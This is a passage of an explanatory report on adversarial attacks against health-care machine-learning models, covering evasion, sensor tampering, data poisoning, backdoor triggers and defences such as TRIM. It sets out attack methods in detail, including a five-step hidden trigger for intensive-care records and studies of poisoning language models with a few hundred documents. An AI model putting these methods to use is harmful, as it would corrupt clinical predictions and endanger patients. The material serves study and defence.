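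In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't query the model may train a substitute on similar data, alter a record to fool the substitute, and hope that the record also fools the real model. This would be the main option against a system like the one in north-east London, which doesn't give residents scores.

### What a real record allows

The gradient attack on the 60-year-old succeeded mathematically, but nobody could submit the altered record. It changed the person's age, which the registration record already holds, and it set smoking to 0.72 and hospital visits to 1.3, when smoking must be "yes" or "no" and visits must be a whole number. If the attacker restores the true age and rounds the other two values, the record has a BMI of 26.5, a "yes" for smoking and one visit. Its logit is 0.65 and its score is 0.66, so the service still phones the person.

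Changes can also be limited to those that the record allows. If the person denies smoking and both emergency visits go missing, the logit falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. Losing one visit instead of two would be enough, because the score would then be exactly 0.5 and the service phones only people above that. These changes are huge by the earlier measure. Denying smoking is a change of 2.5 standard deviations, and losing two visits is a change of 2. An attack limited to 0.7 standard deviations per field could not include either, although denying smoking takes only a tick in a different box.

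The second change is harder to make because data on visits come from the hospital. If the patient only denies smoking, the score is still 0.62. A patient who reports their own BMI could lower the score the rest of the way by claiming 24 instead of 30, but if a nurse measures it, the patient would need help from someone who handles the hospital records.

A realistic attack on records must respect three kinds of limits. The first is **validity**. Ben-Tov and colleagues separate rules about single fields, such as "smoking is 0 or 1", from rules about how fields relate. For example, a false BMI must match the height and weight if the record includes them. Their software finds such relations automatically by searching a database for combinations that never, or almost never, occur.

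A valid record can still be **implausible**. The codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes are next to each other in the standard classification of diseases, but almost no patient has both, so swapping one for the other could look odd beside the rest of the record. The third limit is the **effort and risk** involved in making a change. Lying on a form takes little of either, while a hospital clerk who deletes a visit could lose their job.

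Researchers disagree about how much the validity rules protect models. Earlier researchers found that attacks obeying automatically learned rules succeeded at most 60.0% of the time, and concluded that the rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of rules with a better attack and reached a success rate of 87.6%.

Many studies leave out some of these limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 20 of 53 studies did not consider which fields an attacker could change. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), which presents the testing tool AURORA, still describes constraints on tabular data as little studied.

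Leaving these rules out of a test can make a model look safer than it is. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, point out that a real system may reject a record that breaks a rule, and may calculate extra fields that the attacker doesn't know about. They compared attacks that ignored the rules with attacks that obeyed them, and found that for models trained in the usual way, the two sets of results were unrelated. The example classifier's software, for example, would refuse a smoking value of 0.72. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the attack had failed, although one lie and one missing visit would have worked.

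This is also why results from medical images don't carry over directly. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a one-step gradient attack on a diagnostic model, tested on 150 images. Changing each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%, where guessing would score 33.3%. Tiny changes add up across an image. If 50,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.001, changing every one by 0.02 shifts the logit by 1.0, as much as smoking does in the example. Pixels also share one scale and can take almost any value, so an altered image is still a valid image.

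### Attacks on patients' histories

Longer medical records give an attacker more room. The first experiments used hospital measurements. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Their data held 37,559 records, each with 19 vital signs and laboratory results over 48 hours, and the model's AUC was 0.91. They then looked for the altered record that minimised

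max(logit for the current answer − logit for the wanted answer, 0) + λ × total change

The first part reaches zero when the model switches its answer. The second is the ℓ1 penalty from the table above, weighted by λ. Sun and colleagues chose this penalty because it favours a few large edits over many small ones. Small edits spread across a record could add signs of diseases the patient never had.

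Changing 3% of the values in a patient's record could make the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly expected to live. That is about 27 of 912 values, none of which moved by more than 15% of its range. Switching a prediction from death to survival was harder. Recent measurements usually mattered most, and the same change could have opposite effects a few hours apart, which no one could guess without the model. In two sample patients, a falsely high sodium reading pushed the prediction towards survival if it came several hours before the end of the record, and towards death if it came in the last hour.

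Sun and colleagues gave their attacker the full model and write access to two days of measurements, with no strict limits on the edits. Few people outside a hospital's technical staff could have that access, but it makes sense for the study, which mainly aimed to find the measurements where an accidental error would do the most damage.

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues had described. It used insurance claims to attack models that predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. The attacker could see only the models' scores and could replace up to five of a patient's diagnosis codes, each with another from the same category. A typical heart failure patient had about 164 codes. The program chose which codes to replace by measuring how much the score changed when it left out each visit and each code, then improved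 its choices by trial and error.

In one case, replacing three diagnosis codes lowered a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. The attack replaced a code for lower back pain with one for a neck condition, and the codes for alcohol abuse and chronic lung disease with related ones. Most attempts failed, however. Averaged over three models, the attack reversed a correct prediction for 11.8% of heart failure patients, 14.6% of kidney patients and 15.3% of dementia patients. Random replacements did so for about 1%. The attack's success rate ranged from 3.5% to 26.8% depending on the model.

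A white-box attack on one of the same models did only slightly better for heart failure (12.3% against 9.0%) and kidney disease (10.9% against 8.8%), and worse for dementia. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave little protection if the attacker could keep requesting scores. A billing clerk can choose codes, but could search this way only if the insurer's model returned a score for each draft claim or someone had built a good copy of the model.

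### Reversing a queue with similar codes

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) report much larger effects in *SurvAttack*. They attacked survival models, which predict the time until an event, in this case acute kidney injury. A hospital might use such a model to decide whom to treat first, so the order of the patients matters more than the exact times. The usual measure is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. It uses the same scale as AUC.

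Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used data on 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes each. They trained four models on most of the patients' records and attacked the records of 3,549 others. Of these, 565 had a recorded kidney injury, and the rest had none while the hospital was following them.

For each patient, the program tries removing every code and adding related ones, and sees how far the predicted time moves. A code counts as related if it is a neighbour in the medical classification and usually appears in records alongside the original. A separate neural network measures how similar the record is before and after. Each edit then gets a score:

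h = ΔF × e^(λ × SI)

The program scores each possible edit using ΔF, the change in the predicted time, and SI, the similarity between the edited and original records. A larger λ gives more weight to similarity. The program makes the highest-scoring edits first, testing replacements as it goes, and stops when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity falls below 0.90.

The attack bases its targets on the patients' real outcomes. It makes patients with no recorded injury look urgent and pushes those with an injury down the queue. It also tries to reverse the order among the injured patients.

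| Model | C-index before | After random edits | After SurvAttack | Injured patients only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 | 0.549 → 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 | 0.550 → 0.413 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 | 0.624 → 0.060 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 | 0.653 → 0.064 |

After the attack, DeepSurv put about 94% of pairs in the wrong order. The paper reports a 63.56% reduction in the C-index, but that figure is roughly the drop in percentage points. The relative drop was 92%.

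Getting a C-index as low as 0.057 requires the true outcomes, which nobody has when a hospital is deciding whom to treat first. An attacker who had only DeepSurv's own predictions could reverse its ranking, which would give a C-index of 1 − 0.693, or about 0.31. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might know who is urgent from a doctor's early judgement, but that is a much rougher guide. The last column of the table also shows that the damage was uneven. CoxCC and DeepSurv ranked injured patients only slightly better than chance before the attack, and lost far less than the other two models.

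The edits may be easier to spot than a similarity limit of 0.90 suggests. In the paper's case study, the attack made 11 changes to the record of a patient with 44 codes and still scored 0.96 for similarity. The program added a heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4% of attacks. A doctor would probably notice a heart attack that the patient never had, but a computer that checks only for valid codes would not.

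SurvAttack counts as a black-box attack because it does not require access to the model's internals, but it still needs numeric predictions for thousands of trial records, write access to patients' histories and statistics on which codes occur together. The contractor in the worked example comes closest to having all this, though someone with that much access might find it easier to edit the queue directly. At the reported average of 18 seconds per patient on a powerful workstation, all 3,549 attacks would take about 18 hours.

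### Same data, different models

More recent work builds the validity rules into the attack. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used survival data from intensive-care patients, with 186 fields and 31 rules linking them. One such rule might require that a day's lowest heart rate not be above its highest. Their attack first takes gradient steps, with a penalty for breaking rules and a repair after each step. If this fails, it switches to a genetic search that tries to fool the model while keeping the change small and obeying the rules.

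| Model | Type | True positive rate before | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Neural network | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| RLN | Neural network | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| VIME | Neural network | 72.3% | 50.3% |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 75.5% | 46.0% |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| Random forest | Decision trees | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| TabNet | Neural network | 79.7% | 5.5% |

STG and TabNet performed about equally well before the attack. Afterwards, STG still caught most of its cases and TabNet caught almost none, so an agency that compared only their ordinary test results could easily have picked TabNet. Two tabular foundation models, which make predictions from examples supplied with each query, fell to about 31%. The exact figures need some caution because Simonetto and colleagues had earlier reported 50.3% for STG on the same data, the same number they gave for VIME.

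Djilani and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout, but XGBoost has no gradient, so the attack on it relied entirely on the genetic search, which uses only scores and the list of rules. Longer searches did more damage in their tests on two other models, so the figures in the table are not the worst case.

Attackers who couldn't query the model did much worse. When Djilani and colleagues tested XGBoost on records altered to fool RLN, its true positive rate fell only to 70.7%, compared with 35.7% under direct attack. TabNet's rate stayed at 70.5%, compared with 5.5% under direct attack. Records altered to fool one of the foundation models were more effective, lowering XGBoost's rate to 56.7%. All of these attacks still assume an attacker who can rewrite intensive-care data, which rules out patients and most staff.

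### Altered sensor readings

Attackers could also alter sensor readings, because the readings often pass through a phone before they reach the model. The falls tool that home-care staff use in England takes heart rate and temperature as inputs, so a false reading could in principle change a public health score too.

*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated patient wearing eight medical devices, with models that recognised conditions such as abnormal blood sugar and activities such as sleep. HopSkipJump cut the accuracy of a decision tree by 32.27 percentage points, from 90.16%. A score-based attack lowered a random forest's accuracy by 12.29 points, and the one-step gradient attack lowered a logistic regression's by only 3.02. The attacks can't be ranked from these figures because each figure comes from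 a different model. The paper classes HopSkipJump as a white-box attack, but it needs only the model's answers, so an attacker could cause the largest of these drops without access to the model's internals.

The data are a bigger weakness. Newaz and colleagues drew the 17,000 records from separate public databases, such as one for blood sugar and another for sleep. If a record combines readings from different people, it lacks the links between one person's vital signs that would help expose a false reading.

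Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, describe a more careful attacker, who breaks into the connection between a sensor and its app through a Bluetooth flaw or malware. The attacker changes one or more vital-sign readings and uses the rest of the data on the phone to keep the false values believable. A false heart rate, for example, would still fit the patient's blood pressure. The researchers tested such attacks on data for predicting blood glucose, deaths in hospital and sepsis. In the glucose case, a false reading could lead an app to recommend insulin that the patient doesn't need, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

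A skilled criminal could attack one person this way. Attacking a whole district would require breaking into thousands of phones or compromising the company that collects the readings.

False readings can go undetected because real ones are so irregular. In the glucose data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, a standard statistical test flagged an average of 12% of each patient's genuine values as outliers, and 19% for one patient. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes a detector for false medical data. It caught 68.2% of the attacks on wearable sensors used by healthy people, and small changes were the hardest to tell from normal variation.

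A resident can get a better risk score without breaking into a computer system. If the health service counts steps with a fitness tracker, the resident can lend the tracker to a more active neighbour. Every reading will then be valid and plausible, and will come from a real person.

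## How can bad training data corrupt a health model?

Poisoning attacks alter the records a model learns from. They can change the scores of everyone the model later assesses, including people whose own data are accurate, whereas altering the record of a resident being assessed changes only that resident's score. Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion because the attacker usually can't set the model's weights and can only supply data and wait for the health service to train on it.

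### Choosing data for someone else to train on

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to maximise W(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D + P, θ)

The first half is the attacker's problem. The attacker wants to maximize W, which measures how badly the trained model does on V, a set of untouched records. The second half is ordinary training, where D is the genuine records, P is the attacker's records, L is the loss and θ is the weights.

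Jagielski and colleagues build harmful fake records step by step, because testing every possible set would mean training a new model each time and would take far too long. They start with genuine records whose outcomes they have pushed towards the opposite extreme. They train the model, calculate how a slight change to one fake would affect the damage, change that fake in the most harmful direction and retrain. They repeat this for each fake in turn until the damage stops growing. A white-box attacker can do all this with the service's own data, but a black-box attacker has to train a stand-in model on similar records and hope that the fakes also work on the real one.

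The kind of attack depends on which errors W counts. If it counts errors about everybody, the attack makes the model less accurate overall, and the service has a good chance of noticing because the model does worse on its test set.

W can also count only errors about a chosen group, such as the residents of one district, while the attacker tries to leave everyone else's scores unchanged. This targeted attack is much harder to detect. If 5 of the 1,000 people in the test set live in the district, getting all five wrong lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In a backdoor attack, W counts only errors on records that contain the attacker's trigger. An ordinary test set has no such records, so the model can pass every test the service runs.

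### Flipped labels and invented patients

Label flipping is the simplest method. For the example classifier, the attacker picks some people in the table of past residents who had an unplanned admission and changes their labels from 1 to 0. When the service next trains the model, the model learns to rate similar people as low risk.

Record injection suits an attacker who can add records but can't edit existing ones. The attacker fabricates records of people who resemble the target group, labels them all 0, and submits them through a clinic, a survey or a data feed.

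Injection usually takes many more records than flipping. Suppose that 1,000 training records form a stratum, meaning that they look alike to the model, and that 100 of these people had an admission. A well-fitted model gives them all a score of about 0.10. To bring this down to 0.08, the attacker could flip 20 labels, leaving 80 admissions among 1,000 people. An attacker who can only add records needs 250 fake negatives, because 100 is 8% of 1,250. For a stratum of n records with k admissions, the number of fakes needed to reach a rate r is:

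m = k / r − n

Small groups are much easier to attack. If a rare subgroup has 20 records, 10 of them with an admission, the formula gives 10 / 0.2 − 20 = 30, so 30 fake records cut the admission rate from 50% to 20%. This number doesn't depend on the size of the full dataset, so 30 fakes are enough whether the service holds ten thousand records or ten million. The damage is also greater. The drop from 50% to 20% lowers the logit by 1.39, which is more than the weight on smoking, compared with about 0.25 for a drop from 10% to 8%.

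This only works if the model can tell the subgroup apart from everyone else. If nothing restrains its weights, a logistic regression with a field that marks group membership will match the group's average score to its recorded rate, including the fake records. The example classifier has no such field. If the subgroup were the residents of one village, the 30 fake records would have a tiny effect on everyone's scores, because they would shift the same weights for age, BMI, smoking and visits that every genuine record in the dataset also influences.

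An attacker can sometimes corrupt training data without forging the label. A healthy person who exaggerates their risk on a survey and then stays out of hospital gives the service a misleading record with a true outcome. Thirty people could do this together. Insiders can create far more false records, as the Long Island midwife did with 12,449 false immunisations.

### The first attacks on health data

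More than ten years ago, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues showed that poisoning works on medical datasets. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015; online 2014), they generated fake records to attack six learning algorithms on five health datasets. Their method could push predictions towards a chosen class or just cause errors. It worked when the attacker had only summary statistics about the training data, and in some cases with no access to the data, though less well. They proposed defending against such attacks by watching for unexpected changes in accuracy, but this would miss a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

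The best-known medical example is the warfarin case in Jagielski and colleagues' paper. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. The researchers trained linear regressions to predict a weekly dose from data on 5,700 patients, including their genes and other medicines. They then added fake patients until they made up 20% of the training data.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge regression) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
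|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

Ridge regression and LASSO are versions of linear regression that penalise large weights. The paper's introduction describes 93.49% as the average change in dose for 75% of patients, but according to its results table, 75% of patients had a change of at least 93.49%. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg.

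A prescriber would question many of these doses. Jagielski and colleagues tested only attacks that degrade the model overall, so ordinary accuracy tests should also reveal the problem. Poisoning 8% of the data changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients, roughly half the change caused by poisoning 20%.

These percentages correspond to few fake patients because the training set is small. The researchers sampled 1,400 records and describe using a third of them for training, or about 467. On that basis, 20% poisoning means about 117 fake patients and 8% means about 40.

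Keeping the training data secret would not have helped. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the fake records using a different sample of patients, prediction error was higher than in the original attack, by 9% for LASSO and 30% for ridge regression. On the warfarin data with ridge regression, a much faster attack that used little more than summary statistics did about as well as the full optimisation.

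### Planting a trigger in hospital records

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They trained a model on altered pictures of traffic signs, then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A Post-it note has no obvious equivalent in a medical record, where a strange value may stand out. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, designed a trigger that looks like normal variation. They used records of 21,139 intensive-care patients, each with 17 measurements over 48 hours, and attacked models that predict death in hospital. The attack has five steps:

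1. For each measurement, draw a random 48-hour pattern that varies in the way the real measurement does. A patient's height should hardly move, while blood pressure can go up and down.
2. Scale the pattern so that it is small compared with this normal variation.
3. Choose up to 5% of the training records, all from patients who survived, and add the pattern to them. More than half of the values in the data are missing, and these stay missing.
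4. Change the labels on those records from "survived" to "died".
5. After the hospital has trained its model, add the same pattern to the record of any low-risk patient whom the model should wrongly flag.

The second step uses the Mahalanobis distance of the pattern t, √(tᵀC⁻¹t), where C describes how the measurement varies and how its values at different hours move together. Joe and colleagues capped this distance at 2. Random noise that doesn't follow these relations would have an average distance of about 6.9.

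With the strongest trigger, the attack succeeded 97–100% of the time against a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The success rate rose with the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned records. The models performed about as well as before on ordinary patients. A trigger that hid high-risk patients worked about as well as one that raised false alarms. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a similar result for a language model that predicts death in hospital. The trigger worked 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary patients stayed at about 89%.

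The attack Joe and colleagues describe requires a lot of access, because the attacker must alter measurements and outcomes in the training data and later alter the live record of each patient they want to affect. Recording hundreds of living patients as dead is also risky, because deaths are easy to check against other records.

A logistic regression only adds up weighted fields, but it can still learn a hidden trigger if genuine data have little effect on some of its weights. Gu and colleagues put their trigger in the bottom right corner of pictures of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner was dark in every clean picture. Training on the clean pictures therefore doesn't favor any particular weights for those pixels, so the poisoned pictures determine them. The intensive-care records have 816 values per patient, which also leaves plenty of room for a trigger. The example classifier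 has only four fields, all of which matter for genuine residents, so an attacker could hardly hide a trigger there without changing other people's scores.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping and backdoors on three simple kinds of model that health services might also use. Their data were images, with 8,000 for training. The results for handwritten digits show why a service can't rely on accuracy to find a backdoor:

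| Model | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoored | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 100% |

Flipped labels barely affected the random forest, but the backdoor worked most reliably in it. The forest may have resisted flipping partly because the attack picked wrong labels at random. An attacker who flipped only the admission labels in one subgroup would give the model a consistent pattern to learn.

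### Do a few hundred records always suffice?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system whatever the size of its training set, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. If so, an attacker would not need to poison 5% of a national dataset, because 250 bad images among a million would be enough, and collecting more data would give no protection. The paper reviews 41 security studies and reports no new experiments, so the claim depends on what those studies found.

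The strongest support comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of four sizes, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern also held when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in a later stage of training without changing the model.

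This is good evidence for a near-constant number, but only for triggers in language models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which Abtahi and colleagues also cite, found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could turn a phrase of the attacker's choice into a trigger. According to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier studies they reviewed of this stage of training, including this one, examined what happens when the mix of clean and poisoned data changes. The study therefore does not show that 100 examples would be enough in a much larger dataset.

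The evidence from images is weaker. Abtahi and colleagues write that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to corrupt a network, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million, and cite the journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version used handwritten digits and 8,612 pictures of traffic signs. For the digits, it gives the share of training images that were poisoned and reports success at 10%, which would be about 6,000 images in the standard training set. Abtahi and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper as evidence about vision transformers, a kind of image model introduced after that paper.

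They also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which did conclude that percentages are a poor way to compare attacks. But its results don't support a fixed number either. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the dataset, the number of poisoned images grew with it. If the number alone mattered, the attacks should have become more successful, but there was no consistent trend. In another test, they put 500 poisoned images into a standard dataset and trained networks from scratch. The six attacks succeeded between 0.67% and 26% of the time. These attackers had a harder job than Joe and colleagues' because they had to leave the labels correct and make only small changes to the images.

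Abtahi and colleagues' table of evidence covers language models, image models and scheduling agents, but no tabular risk model. Joe and colleagues used health records, but they varied the poisoned share without varying the size of the dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisoned records.

For a tabular model, much depends on how many genuine records contradict the fakes. The formula for injected records gives very different answers as a dataset grows:

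| What the attacker wants | Fakes needed with 1,000 genuine records | Fakes needed with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's rate from 10% to 8% | 250 | 250,000 |
| Lower the rate from 50% to 20% in a group that makes up 2% of the records | 30 | 30,000 |
| Lower the rate from 50% to 20% in a group that has 20 records however large the dataset | 30 | 30 |

A larger dataset normally contains more people from each group, so the middle row is often the realistic one. The last row applies to groups that stay rare even in a large dataset, such as the patients of one small clinic.

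A trigger that no real patient has is the attacker's best case, because no genuine record contradicts it. Even then, the size of the dataset can matter. Engineers often add a penalty to the loss to keep weights small. Suppose the example classifier has a fifth field that is 0 for every genuine resident. The attacker adds copies of the 60-year-old smoker with this field set to 1 and the label set to 0. If the other weights stay the same, training stops changing the trigger's weight w when the pull of the fakes equals the pull of the penalty:

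(m / N) × score = λ × |w|

Here m is the number of fakes, N is the number of training records, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To lower a triggered record's score from 0.82 to 0.2, w has to reach −2.89. With λ at 0.0001, this takes 15 fakes among 10,000 records but about 1,440 among a million.

This calculation adds the penalty to the average loss, as Jagielski and colleagues do. Some software adds it to the total loss instead. N then drops out of the equation, so if 15 fakes are enough for 10,000 records, they are also enough for a million. Whether more data dilutes the attack can therefore depend on a technical setting that few people outside the engineering team would look at.

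A few hundred records could be more than enough to plant a trigger in a model or distort its predictions for a very small group, but they would be far too few to shift its predictions for a large population. Abtahi and colleagues therefore state the claim too broadly.

### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues apply their estimate to eight hypothetical attack scenarios. The targets are a pneumonia detector, a clinical language model, an operating-room scheduler, a federated pathology model, software that writes up doctors' visits, organ allocation, crisis triage, and a commercial model that many hospitals buy. They describe the scenarios as projections and rate their confidence as medium in five and low in three. A high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

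In the scenario closest to public health, an attacker corrupts the training data without hacking, by recruiting 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, such as unusual chest pain that they blame on stress. Software writes these visits into the patients' records, and the health system later trains its models on them. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, and note that such an attack has no precedent.

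The plan is clever in using true outcomes to mislead the model. Healthy recruits won't go on to have heart attacks, so their records will teach the model that these symptoms are harmless. But the data will also include real patients with similar symptoms, some of whom will have heart attacks. The recruits would need to outnumber these patients or use a phrase that real patients rarely use. If they used a rare phrase, the model would be wrong mainly about people who use it, which limits the harm.

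The paper estimates that attacks would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years. These estimates come from expert judgement and rest partly on the argument that privacy law makes it harder to look for suspicious patterns across patients.

### Models that read labelled rows

An ordinary classifier no longer needs its training records once it has learned its weights, but a tabular foundation model uses labelled records each time it makes a prediction. A developer first trains the model to find patterns in many kinds of tables. A health service then gives it some labelled rows from its own records, called the context, together with the row for a new resident. The model predicts the new resident's label from these examples without changing its weights.

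Someone who changes the labelled rows changes the next prediction, without waiting for retraining. The damage is also easier to undo, since the service only has to find and remove the bad rows.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested poisoning and evasion on the tabular foundation models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Their datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, contain computer network traffic rather than health data, and the task was to separate normal traffic from attacks. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows.

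Ten poisoned rows were enough to create a backdoor. The researchers put a trigger into these rows and labelled them as normal traffic. The models then misclassified 96–100% of attacks containing that trigger as normal traffic, while their accuracy on other traffic hardly changed. Wrong labels without a trigger did much less damage. With 20% of the context mislabelled, TabPFN-2.5 was still 99% accurate on CIC-IDS2017, while TabICL fell to 88%.

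The weakest attacker could only choose which genuine rows went into the context. Nassiri and colleagues filled as much as a fifth of the context with the rows that were hardest to tell from the opposite class. This had no consistent effect, but they didn't test other ways of choosing rows.

The main trigger was obvious because it set several fields to ten standard deviations above their average. With the standard deviation of 5 used earlier, BMI would be above 70, which a range check should reject. The context was also the same size throughout, so the result doesn't show whether ten rows would work among 100,000.

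For comparison, Nassiri and colleagues included the conventional model XGBoost, and the backdoor never worked on it. They trained XGBoost on clean data, so this result doesn't show that it is robust. They cite work by Pleiter and colleagues that produced strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

The evasion attack altered the row to be classified and left the context unchanged. It was a transfer attack, in which the attacker worked out the changes on a substitute model trained on the real model's probability outputs, then used them against the real model. It worked on all three models, including XGBoost, but the attacker could change every field and didn't have to keep the record valid.

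Nassiri and colleagues also tested random changes with the same size limit. With the largest changes on N-BaIoT, the optimised attack reversed 65% of XGBoost's correct predictions, compared with 26% for random changes. For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the difference was less than one percentage point. A model that fragile to random changes could fail on badly recorded data even without an attacker.

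## Which defences work against altered inputs and poisoned data?

Health services can block many crude attacks by checking who sent the data and whether the values make sense. Defences against skilled attackers are less certain, because several looked strong until someone tested them properly. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on measuring AI guardrails, traces this lesson to 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences against altered inputs had seemed strong only because the tests were faulty. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made it a requirement to test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The papers that introduced TRIM and ROAST, two defences tried on patient data, contain no such test.

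### Knowing who sent the data

A provenance record shows who entered each value, when and from which device, and who changed it later. It doesn't show whether a value is true, but it limits the damage once someone discovers a fraud. If a registry stores the name of whoever entered each vaccination, officials can find every entry by a dishonest midwife, remove them all and retrain any model that used them. Abtahi and colleagues make provenance the main defence in two of their eight scenarios, the corrupted transplant records and the poisoned commercial model, but report no test of how well it works.

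Authenticated submission stops outsiders from posing as a genuine source. A sensor holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a short code from each reading. The server checks the code and rejects any reading that doesn't match. Someone who changes a heart rate on its way from the sensor to the phone can't produce a valid code without the key. This would block the attack that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, provided that the sensor calculates the code, because the attacker may control the phone. It would not stop a resident from lending a fitness tracker to a neighbour, or a midwife with a valid login from entering false data.

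Comparing the data with an independent source works better against these people. A health service could check smoking answers against prescriptions for nicotine patches, or the number of vaccine doses a clinic reports against the number delivered. A liar would then have to corrupt both sources. These checks take extra work and cast suspicion on some honest people, since many smokers never ask for patches. Abtahi and colleagues write that American and European privacy rules permit these comparisons for purposes such as security, but that most institutions avoid large-scale searches across identifiable records because they worry about compliance.

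A service can also limit how much one contributor can change the model. In the poisoning example, 30 fake records cut the admission rate in a subgroup of 20 patients from 50% to 20%. If the service accepts at most five records about this subgroup from any one clinic, a dishonest clinic can lower the rate only to 10 out of 25, or 40%. To submit all 30 fake records, the attacker would need six clinics. But some groups are rare because all their members live near the same clinic. If this subgroup were one of them, the limit would discard 15 of the 20 genuine records.

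### Removing suspicious records

The simplest defence during training is to delete records that look unusual. This catches a BMI of 570 but misses a fake patient who resembles the real ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested three older methods against their own poisoning attack. Huber regression gives less weight to records with large errors. RANSAC fits models to random samples and rejects a model if too many records don't fit it. RONI drops a record if including it makes the model noticeably worse.

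Huber regression, RONI and RANSAC were all unreliable defences against poisoned data. On house-price data, the attack raised the error of a ridge regression to about 60 times its normal level. Compared with no defence, Huber regression more than tripled the error under attack, and RONI increased it by 18%. RANSAC did better, but still left the error at 4.66 times normal.

Jagielski and colleagues then proposed TRIM, which looks for records that disagree with the model instead of records that look strange. It has five steps:

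1. Estimate how many of the N records are fake, and call the number of genuine ones n.
2. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
3. Use this model to calculate the error on all N records.
4. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops changing.

In symbols, TRIM looks for the weights θ and the set of records I that

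minimise L(I, θ), where I contains exactly n records

Suppose a simple model predicts the same weekly warfarin dose for everyone. Four genuine patients take 28, 30, 30 and 32 mg, and an attacker adds a fake patient who takes 60 mg. If TRIM's first random selection is the records with doses of 28, 30, 32 and 60 mg, the model predicts their average, 37.5 mg. The fake record has an error of 22.5 mg and no other error is above 9.5 mg, so TRIM drops the fake. The new average is 30 mg, and the next round changes nothing.

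In published tests on the warfarin data and two other datasets, TRIM kept the error of ridge regression and LASSO models within 1% of the error of models trained without any fake data. It took an average of 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data.

However, these tests were favourable to TRIM. The algorithm needs the number of fakes as an input, which a real health service wouldn't know. If the service guesses too low, some fakes remain, and if it guesses too high, TRIM removes real patients' records. The attacker had also designed the fakes to damage an undefended model, and to make predictions worse for everybody instead of for a chosen group.

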